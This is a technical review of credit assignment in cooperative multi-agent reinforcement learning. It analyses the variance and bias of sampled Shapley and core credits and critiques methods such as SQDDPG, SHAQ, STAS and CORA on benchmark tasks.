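Nauman and Cygan (2022), in *On Many-Actions Policy Gradient*, derived an equivalent condition for choosing between several actions per state and more states. When states are independent, extra actions are never the better choice if sampling one takes as much effort as sampling a new state. But in a trajectory, successive states depend on earlier actions, and in four of six simulated control tasks, two actions in each of 1,024 states led to a higher best score than one action in 2,048 states. Coalition sampling doesn't have this advantage because fresh draws at each step have unrelated errors. Positive correlation between steps therefore raises only the first term of the variance, which sampling more orders can't reduce.

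### How much variance the credit removes

Individual credit is supposed to make Var(ψA) smaller than it is with a shared advantage. Kuba, Wen and colleagues (2021), in *Settling the Variance of Multi-Agent Policy Gradients*, trace the variance to three sources: the state, the teammates' actions and the agent's own action. They compare the shared signal with a critic that averages over the teammates' actions, and prove that the extra variance is at most

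(n − 1) ε²G² / (1 − γ²)

where ε is the largest effect one agent's action can have on the advantage, G is the largest length of the log-probability gradient and γ is the discount factor. With COMA's credit, the factor n − 1 disappears. Both results assume an exact critic. *Redistributing Rewards Across Time and Agents for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also treats the teammates' share of the advantage as noise in an agent's gradient. *Descent-Guided Policy Gradient for Scalable Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning* (2026) starts from the same linear growth and removes it by mixing in a guidance gradient whose variance doesn't depend on the number of agents.

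A similar argument covers Shapley credit when coalition values average over the current policies. Agent i's marginal contribution to coalition C is then

E[Q | a_C, aᵢ] − E[Q | a_C]

The second term doesn't depend on agent i's action, so its product with ψ averages to zero. The product of the first term with ψ has the same average as ψQ because the agents choose independently. Every marginal contribution therefore gives the correct expected gradient, whichever coalition the agent joins. Coin-flip sampling, which produces Banzhaf credits, also leaves the expected gradient unchanged. Assigning default actions to absent agents does change it, to the gradient for a team whose absent members take the default.

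The choice of coalition does affect the variance. In the three-agent example, suppose each agent takes part with probability 1/2, and ψ is 1/2 when it takes part and −1/2 when it stays out. An exact critic gives these variances per time step:

| Credit signal | Agent 1 | Each carrier |
|---|---|---|
| Shared advantage | 0.84 | 1.97 |
| COMA | 0.42 | 0.42 |
| Exact Shapley | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| One order, exact policy averages | 0.19 | 0.19 |
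| One order, 1 replacement action per agent | 2.11 | 0.98 |
| One order, 16 replacement actions per agent | 0.31 | 0.24 |
| 16 orders, each with 1 new replacement action per agent | 0.21 | 0.14 |

When the policy averages over absent agents' actions are exact, sampling one order per step already gives less than half the variance of COMA. The rows with replacement actions instead draw a replacement for every agent's action, start from the critic's value for those replacements, and swap in the actual actions one agent at a time. With a single replacement, agent 1's variance is two and a half times that of the shared advantage, because its contribution is 0 whenever the replacement matches its actual action and often 6 or −6 otherwise. One order per step is therefore a good choice only if the averages over absent agents are accurate.

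The last two rows use the same number of critic evaluations, but sixteen orders with one replacement each do better because they reduce both kinds of noise. With a fixed number of evaluations, the best way to estimate Shapley credit is to sample one replacement per order.

An agent's contribution to the empty coalition, E[Q | aᵢ] − V(s), has the same expected gradient as exact Shapley credit but can have lower variance, because it averages over the teammates' actions. In this example its variance is zero. With an exact critic and exact averages, variance alone is therefore no reason to prefer Shapley credit to this simpler signal.

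### Steps that turn noise into bias

The formula for Var(ĝ) holds only if the update is linear in the credit. But many training systems process the credits before the update in ways that treat positive and negative errors differently.

One such step is to keep only positive credit. Zhao, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Optimistic Multi-Agent Policy Gradient*, set negative advantages to zero so that a teammate's mistake doesn't discourage a good action. Their method beat strong baselines on 13 of 19 tasks and matched them on the others, but they left stochastic environments to future work. An identity in *ReLU to the Rescue* (2023) shows what happens to noise:

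max(0, x) = x/2 + |x|/2

If the true credit is zero and the noise is normal with standard deviation σ, the first term averages zero and the second averages 0.40σ. Sampling four times as many orders per step halves this bias, but a larger batch doesn't change it. A softer version of the method multiplies negative advantages by η instead of removing them, which reduces the bias to 0.40σ(1 − η).

Adding the same amount to the credit of every action an agent can take wouldn't change the expected gradient. The harm arises when some actions have noisier credit estimates than others. For example, if an action has a true credit of zero and its estimate has normal error with σ = 1, setting negative estimates to zero raises its average credit to 0.40, which is higher than that of an action with a reliably estimated credit of 0.1.

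Taking the lower of two critics' estimates causes the opposite bias. Fujimoto, van Hoof and Meger (2018) introduced this step in *Addressing Function Approximation Error in Actor-Critic Methods* and accepted underestimates as less harmful than overestimates. He and Hou (2020) prove in *Reducing Estimation Bias via Weighted Delayed Deep Deterministic Policy Gradient* that the bias is −0.56σ when the critics' errors are independent and normal. *Parameter-free Reduction of the Estimation Bias in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) argues that in practice the two errors are neither independent nor centred on zero. A positive correlation ρ between them shrinks the bias to −0.56σ√(1 − ρ).

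Sampling noise can add to this bias. If each critic used its own 16 replacement actions, taking the minimum would lower v({1}) in the three-agent example by 0.37 on average, even with perfect critics. In CORA, Ji and colleagues evaluate both critics on the same replacement actions, so both estimates share this noise and it doesn't cause a bias. Underestimates that differ between coalitions generally don't cancel in the Shapley value, but an equal underestimate of every coalition except the empty and the grand coalition does, because an agent's marginal contribution falls as much when it arrives first as it rises when it arrives last.

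Many systems also normalise credits by subtracting the batch mean and dividing by the batch standard deviation. Qi, Zhou and Lee (2026), in *Best Practice Critic Optimization*, found in language-model training that this keeps updates large when the true advantages have almost vanished. If only sampling noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 remains, normalising multiplies it by ten. Earlier in training, the noise inflates the standard deviation, so normalising shrinks the true signal. Normalising also doesn't remove existing bias. *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased* (2026) proves for a related method that dividing by the standard deviation only rescales the bias.

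Subtracting the mean can also make positive credits negative. If every step in a batch had Shapley credits of (4, 1, 1), normalising all agents together would subtract 2 and leave the two carriers with negative credit. Subtracting a constant is harmless in a linear update, but a later operation that keeps only positive credit would remove the carriers' credit entirely.

Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), the update rule in CORA, makes several passes over a batch and limits how far they move the policy. Let r be an action's probability under the new policy divided by its probability under the policy that collected the data. For an estimated credit Â, PPO maximises

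min( rÂ, clip(r, 1 − δ, 1 + δ) Â )

where clip keeps r between the two limits and δ is often 0.2. At the start, r is 1 and the gradient is linear in Â. Once r exceeds 1 + δ, positive credits have no further effect, but negative ones still push the probability down. For an action with a true credit of zero, these pushes average 0.40σ. Below 1 − δ, only positive credits act, and they push it back up by the same amount. Noise near the limits therefore pulls the policy back towards its starting point. This happens to good actions too, though an action with a true credit of σ feels a pull of only 0.08σ.

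*A Closed-Loop Non-Asymptotic Convergence Analysis of PPO with Learned Critics and Clipping* (Su, Liu and colleagues, 2026) bounds the error from clipping in single-agent PPO. The bound grows with the square of the largest advantage estimate and shrinks when the new policy stays close to the old one. It doesn't cover normalisation, which would need a separate bias term. CORA makes ten passes over every batch, but repeated passes don't average out sampling noise unless the system draws new coalitions for each pass.

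Restoring efficiency by multiplying all credits by v(N) divided by their sum also introduces bias, because the step is nonlinear. When agents sample their own coalitions, adding an equal share of any shortfall to each agent is linear and causes no bias. In the three-agent example with one draw per agent, all three estimates are zero 23% of the time and cannot be rescaled. In the remaining cases, the rescaled credits average (4.39, 0.81, 0.81) instead of (4, 1, 1). With advantages, the sum can also be close to zero or have the wrong sign, and rescaling then produces huge or reversed credits.

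Squaring a noisy credit biases critic training. SQDDPG, by Wang and colleagues, penalises the squared difference between the team's return and the sum of the credits. The expected square of a noisy sum includes its variance, so if each agent draws its own coalitions, the loss favours contributions that barely change from one coalition to the next, even if they vary more in the actual task. Using the same order for every agent avoids this, because the sum is then constant.

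### Sampled core credit is wrong on average

Core credit comes from an optimisation problem, so it isn't linear in the sampled coalition values. Its average over infinitely many samples can differ from the true core allocation even if every coalition value is exact.

The three-agent example, with idle substitutes, has six proper coalitions (nonempty coalitions other than the grand coalition). Suppose the system samples three of them at each step, requires a nonnegative slack and chooses the allocation with the smallest norm. There are 20 possible samples:

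- Four contain both {1,2} and {1,3}, which gives the true core allocation, (6, 0, 0).
- Six contain {1,2} but not {1,3}, which gives (3, 3, 0), and another six contain {1,3} but not {1,2}, which gives (3, 0, 3).
- Four contain neither, which gives (2, 2, 2).

The average is (3.4, 1.3, 1.3). Sampled Shapley credit, by comparison, averages to exactly (4, 1, 1) for any number of orders.

| Proper coalitions sampled | Average credit, agent 1 | Average credit, each carrier |
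|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.33 | 1.83 |
| 3 | 3.40 | 1.30 |
| 5 | 5.00 | 0.50 |
| 6 | 6.00 | 0.00 |

In a batch of 1,000 such steps, agent 1's average core credit is 2.6 too low, with a standard error of only 0.04. Consistent results across batches are therefore no evidence that the sample of coalitions is large enough. Always including the coalitions that leave out one agent would remove the bias in this example.

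The bias pulls the credits towards an equal division, as does CORA's penalty on their variance. This may help training, since the exact core gives the carriers no reinforcement for carrying. If so, the benefit comes from the tie-breaking rule and the missing conditions, and it would shrink as the system sampled more coalitions.

### Four sources of error

For Shapley credit, the noise from sampled coalitions and from sampled policy actions can be written separately. Suppose each of the M orders uses K new replacement actions for every absent agent. Then

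Var(ĝ) = (1/B) × [ Var(ψA) + E[ψ²] ( σ_c²/M + σ_a²/(MK) ) ]

where σ_c² is the variance from choosing an order and σ_a² is the variance from drawing one set of replacement actions. Randomness in the environment enters through Var(ψA), along with the variation in the states and in the agents' own actions. Critic error is mostly a bias, so it doesn't appear in this formula.

| Added computation | Sampled coalitions | Sampled policy actions | Critic error | Environment randomness |
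|---|---|---|---|---|
| More orders (M) | Falls | Falls if each order has new draws | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| More replacement actions (K) | Unchanged | Falls | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| More critic training | Unchanged | Unchanged | Usually falls | Unchanged |
| Larger batch (B) | Falls | Falls | Falls only if the critic learns from the extra data | Falls |

The last row assumes linear credit. With core credit or any of the nonlinear steps above, a larger batch reduces the variance but not the bias.

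Shapley credit also changes how much the policy update depends on observed rewards and how much on the critic. CORA estimates v(N) by generalised advantage estimation, which combines observed rewards with critic predictions, and takes the other coalition values from the critic alone. If a Shapley method did the same, a random error in v(N) would enter each agent's credit with weight 1/n, compared with weight 1 under a shared advantage. For ten agents, the variance from this error would be a hundred times smaller, but nine tenths of the expected gradient would come from coalition values that depend entirely on the critic. If each agent were instead credited with its contribution to the empty coalition, the whole gradient would come from the critic.

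Critic errors can also build up over time. Fujimoto and colleagues show that a critic trained on its own later predictions accumulates the errors of future steps. Su and colleagues describe a feedback loop in which critic errors change the policy, which then changes the values the critic has to learn. One safeguard that adds little computation is to restrict the critic to possible values. When Qi and colleagues limited a critic's predictions to the range of the reward, an unstable language-model training run became stable. In the three-agent example, the same safeguard would keep every prediction between 0 and 6, which would rule out the quadratic critic's 6.75.

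## Training agents with sampled Shapley credits

Most published methods for training agents with sampled Shapley credit average a neural network's predictions rather than differences between coalition values, so the credit's accuracy depends on what the network has learned to predict as well as on the number of samples M.

### SQDDPG fits only the sum

In SQDDPG, Wang and colleagues give each agent a network that predicts its marginal contribution from the state and the actions of the agents present. One training step works as follows:

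1. Draw a batch of past time steps from memory.
2. For each agent, draw M coalitions of teammates with the Shapley probabilities, and replace the absent agents' actions with zeros.
3. Average the M predictions to get the agent's credit, φ̂ᵢ.
4. Adjust the agent's policy in the direction that raises its credit.
5. Adjust the networks to reduce the loss

½ [ r + γ Σᵢ φ̂ᵢ(s′, a′) − Σᵢ φ̂ᵢ(s, a) ]²

Here r is the team reward, γ is the discount factor, and s′ and a′ are the next state and joint action. Each policy outputs a single action, and step 4 follows the derivative of the credit with respect to that action. The derivative of an average is the average of the derivatives, so sampling noise with a mean of zero still averages out over a batch.

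The loss in step 5 never compares a prediction with the value of a coalition. Suppose the three-agent task lasts one step and all agents use the same random order. Correct marginal contributions then add up to the team reward, so the loss is zero. The loss is also zero if the networks assign the whole reward to the last agent in the order and nothing to the others. Averaged over all orders, those predictions give equal credits of (2, 2, 2), which, as noted earlier, fit as well as (4, 1, 1).

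The paper's pseudocode instead draws coalitions separately for each agent. In some draws, correct contributions then don't add up to the team reward, so the loss penalises them. Suppose each agent takes part with probability 1/2, the data are unlimited and the networks can represent any function of the actions they receive. With M = 1, the loss is lowest when the credits for full participation, measured from each agent's average credit, are (2.42, 0.71, 0.71). The exact Shapley credits are (2.75, 0.5, 0.5). Each agent gets full credit for its own action's separate effect, but part of every two-agent effect goes to the third agent, because its network sometimes receives both of the others' actions. A larger M barely helps, because the credits only move towards (2.45, 0.65, 0.65).

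Wang and colleagues' argument that Shapley credits lead to the best team outcome doesn't close this gap, because it relies on the Shapley value being in the core. As shown earlier, their superadditivity condition doesn't guarantee that. They also concede that their method may reach only a local optimum in practice.

### From three agents to twenty cars

The paper compares different values of M on one task, Cooperative Navigation, in which three agents must cover three targets. The team loses reward in proportion to each target's distance from the nearest agent, and 1 more for a collision. Over 5,000 training episodes, SQDDPG learned faster with larger M, but M = 1 reached nearly the same final reward. Wang and colleagues therefore used M = 1 in all their other experiments to save computation.

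This is a very small test of sampling. Each agent has two teammates, who form four possible subsets. The output of SQDDPG's network also depends on the order in which the teammates arrive, so there are five possible inputs. Averaging the five predictions with the right weights would have given the exact average. The result fits the earlier finding that one sample per step can be enough when its errors average out over a batch, but it doesn't show how large those errors become in a bigger team.

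The largest test was Traffic Junction, in which cars follow fixed routes and can only accelerate or brake. Each car observes the 3 × 3 grid of squares around it, and an episode succeeds if no cars collide. In the table, independent DDPG trains each agent with its own local critic, and MADDPG gives each agent a critic that receives all agents' actions and predicts the shared return.

| Version | Maximum number of cars | Independent DDPG | COMA | MADDPG | SQDDPG |
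|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 5 | 93.1% | 93.0% | 93.7% | 93.3% |
| Medium | 10 | 84.2% | 82.5% | 87.9% | 89.0% |
| Hard | 20 | 65.0% | 85.3% | 84.2% | 87.0% |

With 20 cars, each car has 524,288 possible subsets of teammates, and SQDDPG sampled one of them per estimate. It still had the highest success rate, 1.7 percentage points above COMA and 2.8 above MADDPG. The results include no measure of variation between training runs, so these leads may be partly due to chance. Traffic also suits rough sampling, because a collision usually involves only a few nearby cars and most of the others make little difference to a car's contribution.

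### Critic differences in StarCraft

Li and colleagues avoid SQDDPG's weakly determined contributions by training an ordinary critic on the team's return and subtracting its outputs. For agent i and a sampled set S that contains it, the marginal contribution is

Q(s, a with S∖{i} at the default) − Q(s, a with S at the default)

The critic's output for the actual joint action cancels out. The credit is the average of five such differences. Each agent then trains its own value network, Qᵢ, to predict this credit under a squared loss. The mean minimises that loss, so Qᵢ averages out the sampling noise over many stored steps. This averaging doesn't remove systematic errors, such as those from the zero vectors used as default actions.

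The tests use StarCraft II battles in which each agent controls one unit and the game's built-in AI controls the enemy. QMIX learns a value for each agent and combines them with a function that rises whenever any one of them rises. QPD uses the same critic design as Li and colleagues but divides credit by integrated gradients, a method that adds up the critic's derivatives along a path of inputs. The table gives mean win rates:

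| Map | Agents | QMIX | QPD | SQDDPG | Li and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3m | 3 | 100% | 99% | 65% | 99% |
| 8m | 8 | 100% | 95% | 90% | 97% |
| 2s3z | 5 | 100% | 98% | 55% | 100% |
| 1c3s5z | 9 | 90% | 72% | 2% | 60% |
| 3s5z | 8 | 67% | 80% | 1% | 90% |
| 3s5z_vs_3s6z | 8 | 0% | 5% | 0% | 20% |

Li and colleagues' method was clearly best on the last two maps, but on 1c3s5z it was 30 points behind QMIX. They attribute this gap to the Colossus, a powerful unit that everyone should attack first, which they say makes individual skill more important than cooperation. They don't test this explanation. Too few samples could also be the cause, although the method did well with the same number of samples on maps with eight agents.

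The comparison with QPD is the most informative because the two methods' critics have the same design. Sampled Shapley credit was better by 2 to 15 points on four maps, equal on one and worse by 12 points on 1c3s5z. Li and colleagues also compared their method with a version that changes only one agent's action at a time. The Shapley version did better on 3m and 8m, but not on 2s3z, and its results varied less between runs. All three maps are easy, so this comparison doesn't show whether Shapley credit caused the wins on the hard maps.

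### The choice of five subsets

Li and colleagues tested different numbers of samples, M, on 2s3z. Four samples were enough for a good result, but they chose five for stability. Each sample needs two critic evaluations, so five agents with five samples each use up to 50 evaluations per time step. Evaluating all 32 coalitions of this team would have taken less computation and removed the sampling error. With five samples per agent, sampling starts to save computation at six agents, and with nine agents it takes at most 90 evaluations instead of 512.

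The paper says only that it draws the subsets "randomly", and its formula averages over them without weights. This average correctly estimates Shapley credits if the subsets come from random orders or if their sizes are equally likely. If every subset is equally likely, it estimates Banzhaf credits instead. In a team of eight where everyone is essential, an agent would then receive on average 1/128 of the reward instead of 1/8.

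Li and colleagues say their approximation "might slightly break" efficiency and symmetry, but they expect little effect on performance. Sampling subsets separately for each agent with the Shapley probabilities would preserve both properties on average. If all subsets are equally likely, symmetry still holds on average, but efficiency fails no matter how many subsets the method samples.

### SHAQ samples a correction factor

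The four researchers who developed SQDDPG later designed a method that relies less on sampling. Wang, Gu and colleagues (2021), in *SHAQ*, have each agent learn a value Q̂ᵢ for its own actions, and estimate the team's value as

Σᵢ δᵢ Q̂ᵢ

The weight δᵢ is 1 when agent i takes the action it currently rates highest, and a learned factor α̂ᵢ otherwise. When all weights are 1, SHAQ becomes VDN, an older method that adds up the agents' values.

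SHAQ uses sampling only to calculate α̂ᵢ. It draws ten random orders of the agents and, for each order, averages the Q̂ values of the teammates who come before agent i. A small network takes this average and Q̂ᵢ as inputs and returns a nonnegative number. SHAQ then adds 1 to the mean of the ten outputs to get α̂ᵢ. It never computes a coalition's value or subtracts one coalition's value from another's.

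In one StarCraft battle with five agents, α̂ᵢ settled at about 1.10, so the samples changed the weight of a lower-rated action by only roughly 10%. This correction still seems useful, because several fixed weights near 1.10 gave worse results.

SHAQ's credits also differ from ordinary Shapley values. The paper derives a solution in which all agents receive equal credit whenever each acts optimally, whatever their roles. In the three-agent example, each agent would receive 2, although the Shapley values are (4, 1, 1). Two predators catching prey had similar learned credits, 4.29 and 4.06, which the researchers treat as confirmation of the theory. This result supports equal division at the optimum, but it doesn't show that SHAQ can measure unequal contributions.

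The paper also repeats the confusion between superadditivity and convexity. It states its condition only for coalitions with no members in common, which is superadditivity, but its appendix applies the inequality to overlapping coalitions, which requires convexity.

However, SHAQ beat every other method on five of six hard StarCraft maps, and only a variant of QMIX did better on the sixth. In a separate comparison on three maps, SQDDPG learned on only one, 3m. Wang and colleagues think SQDDPG struggled because its network treats different arrival orders of the same coalition as different inputs. With eight agents, an agent can join 13,700 ordered coalitions but only 128 unordered ones. SHAQ avoids this problem by averaging over the coalition's members.

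With larger M, SHAQ learned more slowly but more consistently, whereas SQDDPG learned faster. The two results are hard to compare because M affects the estimate of the entire credit in SQDDPG but only the estimate of a weight in SHAQ. The StarCraft experiments used M = 10 regardless of team size, so on a map with two agents, SHAQ drew ten orders even though only two exist.

### One reward for a whole episode

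*STAS* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) covers tasks in which the team receives its reward only at the end of an episode, so the method must divide that reward over time as well as between agents. One attention network combines information from earlier time steps. A second then receives a random subset of teammates and predicts agent i's marginal contribution at that step. The average over K subsets becomes the agent's reward, which an ordinary method such as PPO uses to update the policy.

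The training loss is the squared difference between the episode's return and the sum of all credits. With three agents and 50 time steps, the sum of 150 credits is fitted to a single number. Differences between episodes provide more information, but the loss still has no target for any individual contribution.

As printed, the STAS formula for removing absent agents has a flaw. It multiplies their attention scores by zero before applying softmax, the function that converts scores into positive weights by giving a score x a weight proportional to eˣ. A score of zero therefore gets a weight proportional to 1, so the absent agents still affect the result. Setting their scores to minus infinity would remove them. The paper also doesn't specify the probabilities for drawing subsets, so the method may be averaging with Banzhaf weights.

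In the first test, two agents had to unlock each other's rooms in the right order to reach a treasure. STAS succeeded in about 90% of episodes after 30,000 training episodes. SQDDPG began to improve only after 60,000 episodes and reached about 65%, while COMA never succeeded. STAS also did better than the other methods in navigation and predator-prey tasks. These results are good evidence that dividing a delayed reward over time helps, but weaker evidence that sampled Shapley credits help, because the other methods did not divide the reward over time.

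Chen and colleagues tried one, three and five samples in a predator-prey task with three predators. One sample gave the lowest and least stable rewards, and three did nearly as well as five. Each predator has only four possible subsets of teammates, so the exact average would have needed fewer predictions than five samples did.

### Adding Shapley credit to a shared signal

Ding and colleagues' theory divides half of the team's value equally and the other half by Shapley value, but their training update adds the sampled credit to the full shared signal. The shared part of the update uses new actions from the current policies. The Shapley part uses stored actions and multiplies the credit by the gradient of a transformed log-probability.

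Stored actions come from older policies, so the earlier argument that Shapley credit leaves the expected gradient unchanged doesn't apply. Yet a variant that used new actions for the Shapley part failed to learn any of the three tasks on which the researchers tried it. They blame unstable credit estimates. They train the critic on the team's return but give no separate loss for the function that predicts marginal contributions, so this explanation is hard to assess.

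The paper also wrongly claims that the half-and-half division is always in the core of a convex game. Suppose agent 1 earns 1 alone, agent 2 earns 0 alone, and together they earn 1. This game is convex and its Shapley values are (1, 0). The mixed credits are (0.75, 0.25), so agent 1 receives less than it could earn alone. The proof divides half of each coalition's own value equally among its members, when it should divide half of the whole team's value equally among all agents.

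The method had the best results on all 21 of the paper's tasks, which included robot hands passing objects and simulated robots with a separate agent for each joint or group of joints. It used two samples per credit for the robot hands and three for the tasks from the Multi-Agent Particle Environment, a widely used benchmark. Removing either the individual credit or the shared signal lowered performance. Increasing the number of samples, M, improved the results in the three tasks where Ding and colleagues varied it, but required more computation.

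These experiments are the best evidence for using sampled credit as a supplement to a shared signal. The shared signal still points each agent in the right direction on average when its individual credit is inaccurate. Adding sampled credit improved on the shared signal alone, which shows that the added term was useful but not that it was close to a Shapley value.

### Work from 2026

*An Axiomatic Framework for Reinforcement Learning in Open Multi-Agent Systems* (November 2026) trains credits to satisfy the Shapley axioms instead of using sampled coalition values, with the aim of making learning more stable. It addresses ad hoc teamwork, in which agents must cooperate with teammates they did not train with. SQDDPG's loss enforces only the efficiency axiom, which many different credits satisfy. All the axioms together determine the Shapley value uniquely, but learning whether an agent ever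 adds anything still requires some information about smaller coalitions.

*When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) explains that efficiency, the requirement that credits add up to the team's return, matters most when a system uses the credits as learning targets, as Li and colleagues do. Difference rewards, which credit each agent with what the team would lose without it, generally don't meet this requirement. The 2026 paper also describes SQDDPG and SHAQ as sampling approximations of the Shapley formula. This overstates how closely either method follows the formula, since SQDDPG averages contributions that its loss doesn't determine correctly, and SHAQ samples only a weight.

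*Counterfactual Shapley Credit Assignment* (2026) treats the actions in an episode, rather than the agents, as the players. It replaces each reward with the action's expected Shapley credit and proves that this leaves the optimal policy unchanged. The approach could help with delayed rewards, but it divides credit over time rather than between teammates.

### Rewards and the accuracy of credits

None of the experiments with SQDDPG, SHAQ, STAS or the methods of Li and Ding compares sampled credits with exact Shapley values. The closest check is a predator-prey test by Wang and colleagues, which correlates each predator's credit with the reciprocal of its distance to the prey. The correlation was 0.32 for SQDDPG, 0.13 for COMA and 0.01 for MADDPG. Chen and colleagues later measured 0.36 for STAS and 0.27 for SQDDPG in their own version of the test.

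These correlations show that the credits contain some sensible information about individual agents, but at a correlation of 0.36, a linear relationship with this measure of closeness explains only 13% of the variation in credit. Closeness is also not the same as contribution. A system that ignored coalitions and set each predator's credit to the reciprocal of its distance would have a correlation of 1.

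Final rewards can also improve for reasons unrelated to the accuracy of the credits. STAS tests a variant with several layers of attention, which it describes as giving up some Shapley properties. This variant did better than the standard version in the task with three predators and about as well in the other navigation and pursuit tasks. SHAQ, which aims for equal credit at the optimum, won most of its StarCraft comparisons.

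Even the gains from larger M are ambiguous, because more samples bring an average closer to its expected value whether that value is a Shapley credit or the average output of a badly trained network. In the three-agent experiments, an exact average would have needed only five predictions per agent in SQDDPG and four in STAS. Training once with that average and once with M samples would have isolated the effect of sampling error. Comparing the exact average with credits from measured coalition values would have measured the network's error.

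## Training agents with sampled core credits

CORA, the method of Ji and colleagues, computes coalition values from critics and then solves a small optimisation problem at every time step to turn them into core credits. SQDDPG instead trains a network to predict marginal contributions.

### One CORA update

In the 2026 revision, an update has five steps:

1. Collect a batch of time steps with the current policies.
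2. For each time step, estimate v(N) by generalised advantage estimation.
3. Draw a set of coalitions and estimate each v(C) as described earlier, with K sets of replacement actions for the absent agents and the lower of the two critics' averages.
4. Solve the program below to get a credit Aᵢ for each agent.
5. Update each agent's policy by PPO with Aᵢ as its advantage, and train the critics on the batch.

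The program in step 4 is

minimise e + λ Σᵢ (Aᵢ − v(N)/n)²
subject to Σᵢ Aᵢ = v(N), e ≥ 0
and Σ_{i∈C} Aᵢ + e ≥ v(C) for every sampled coalition C

This is the sampled least-core program with a variance penalty added as the second term of the objective. The penalty grows as the credits move away from an equal division and is meant to avoid giving all the credit to one agent. The revision sets λ to 0.01.

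### Protecting an action from a teammate's mistake

In the two-agent case from the beginning of this report, agent 1's action has an advantage of 5 when agent 2 behaves as usual. Agent 2's action has an advantage of −5 when agent 1 behaves as usual, and the two actions together also have an advantage of −5. The conditions are

A₁ ≥ 5 − e, A₂ ≥ −5 − e, A₁ + A₂ = −5

Adding the two inequalities gives −5 ≥ −2e, so e must be at least 2.5. At e = 2.5, the only solution is A₁ = 2.5 and A₂ = −7.5. The policy update then makes agent 1's action more likely and agent 2's less likely, whereas a shared advantage of −5 would make both less likely.

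| Credit signal | Agent 1 | Agent 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Shared advantage | −5 | −5 |
| COMA | 0 | −10 |
| Shapley value | 2.5 | −7.5 |
| Least core | 2.5 | −7.5 |

The Shapley credits are the same, as they always are for two agents with an empty core. This example therefore supports using coalition values, but not preferring the core to the Shapley value.

A three-agent example in the same paper does distinguish core credits from Shapley credits. The coalition values are −1 for {1}, −2 for {2}, −2 for {3}, 1 for {1,2}, 0 for {1,3}, 5 for {2,3} and −2 for the whole team. Agents 2 and 3 do well together, but adding agent 1 lowers the value from 5 to −2. Ji and colleagues give (−4, 1, 1) with a slack of 4 as a feasible allocation. The smallest possible slack is 3.33, with credits of (−3.67, 1.33, 0.33). The Shapley credits are (−1.83, 0.17, −0.33), and agent 3's negative credit discourages its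 part in the good combination.

Whether the core credit is better here depends on the purpose of the update. Agent 3's action has an advantage of −2 when its teammates behave as usual, so the exact policy gradient would make the action less likely. The core credit makes it more likely in this sample because the action is valuable together with agent 2's new action. This can help a team leave a local optimum that no agent can leave alone, but it can also reinforce actions that are bad for the team as it currently behaves.

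The first version of Ji and colleagues' paper gives a general proof that core credits lead agents to increase the team's value. The proof uses the fact that Q(s, a) equals V(s) plus the sum of the credits, so Q rises when any credit rises. But this is true of any credits that add up to the advantage, including the two-agent credits when they are swapped. The revision adds lower bounds on how much an update improves a coalition's actions, though several of these bounds require a standard assumption about the form of the function that estimates advantages.

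### How large the penalty can be

The first version prints the program with λ = 1. In the two-agent case, that would give credits of (−2.25, −2.75) and a slack of 7.25, which would no longer protect agent 1's good action. The program gives the least-core credits only if λ is at most 0.05. In the three-agent example with the key and idle substitutes, λ = 1 gives (2.17, 1.92, 1.92), close to an equal division, and λ must be at most about 0.042 to give the core allocation (6, 0, 0). The first version also describes replacing the squared penalty with a linear approximation for speed, so its experiments may not have had exactly this problem.

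A coefficient of 0.01 is small enough in both cases that the penalty only breaks ties, so it doesn't prevent (6, 0, 0) or give the carriers any credit.

The right λ also depends on the units of the reward, because the slack grows in proportion to the reward and the penalty grows with its square. If the team with the key earned 60 instead of 6, λ = 0.01 would give (36.7, 11.7, 11.7) rather than (60, 0, 0). Anyone reusing CORA on a new task should therefore rescale the advantages or retune λ.

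*Seeing Through Distractions* (2026) uses the least core for attribution rather than for training agents. It avoids this dependence by first finding the smallest slack and then breaking ties in a second program, as Yan and Procaccia do. To do the same, CORA would have to solve two programs for every time step.

### What the sampling theorem guarantees

Like Yan and Procaccia's theorem, Ji and colleagues' limits the chance that a newly drawn coalition violates its condition to δ, with confidence 1 − Δ. The two versions of the paper differ in how many coalitions this takes. The first requires on the order of

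(n + 2 + log(1/Δ)) / δ²

coalitions, and the revision adds a factor of log(1/δ). For ten agents, δ = Δ = 0.05 and hidden constants of 1, the first version's bound is about 6,000 coalitions, compared with the revision's 15,600. The two bounds don't contradict each other, since the revision's is simply more cautious.

The more important difference from Yan and Procaccia is that their guarantee uses the true least-core slack e*, while CORA's theorem covers only the slack ê that its program returns. Yan and Procaccia can use e* because their program minimises only the slack, and removing conditions from such a program can never raise it. CORA minimises the slack plus a penalty. Removing conditions can't raise that total, but the slack itself can end up above e*.

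Such a guarantee is weak when the penalty is large. In the example with the key and λ = 1, the slack is 1.92, which is enough to make almost any division look acceptable. Every coalition satisfies its condition, even though {1,2} receives 4.08 instead of 6.

Part of the stronger guarantee still holds. Let P be the sum of squared deviations for the most equal least-core allocation. That allocation is one candidate for the sampled program, with a total of e* + λP, so the program's minimum, and therefore the returned slack, is at most e* + λP. With λ = 0.01, the slack exceeds e* by at most 0.24 in the example with the key and 0.5 in the two-agent case. Reporting ê alongside the credits would show whether it is small compared with the coalition values.

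The lower scenario bound described earlier also applies to CORA, because its program is convex and the penalty makes the solution unique. As before, the guarantee is for ê rather than e*.

None of these bounds limits the error in the credits. In the two-agent case, a sample containing only {2} gives (−2.5, −2.5), and agent 1's action is no longer protected. A sample containing only {1} gives (5, −10). If the two samples are equally likely, the average is (1.25, −6.25). Sampling generally pulls core credit towards equal division in this way.

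### Results on six kinds of task

The first version of CORA used every coalition in its main experiments, so those results test core credit without sampling error. The experiments used five training runs per setting unless stated otherwise.

The simplest tasks are matrix games, in which a table gives the team's reward for every joint action. In one version, the rewards are random numbers between −10 and 20. A harder version has 5, 10 or 15 peaks on a background of rewards between −10 and 0, so the reward usually falls if only one agent moves away from a peak. CORA learned faster and reached higher returns than the other methods in both versions.

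In the differential game, two agents each choose a number between −5 and 5. The two numbers give a point on a landscape with several hills, and the reward is the height at that point. Ji and colleagues compared CORA with MAPPO, which is PPO with a shared advantage, HAPPO, which updates the agents one after another, and the optimistic method, which ignores negative advantages. CORA beat all three with or without the variance penalty. They suggest that the penalty restricts exploration among the hills, but they also report that it often improves performance, so its effect isn't clear.

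They then moved to four established test environments:

- In VMAS, a simulator of simple robots, two or four agents had to let each other through a corridor, and another group had to reach separate goals without colliding.
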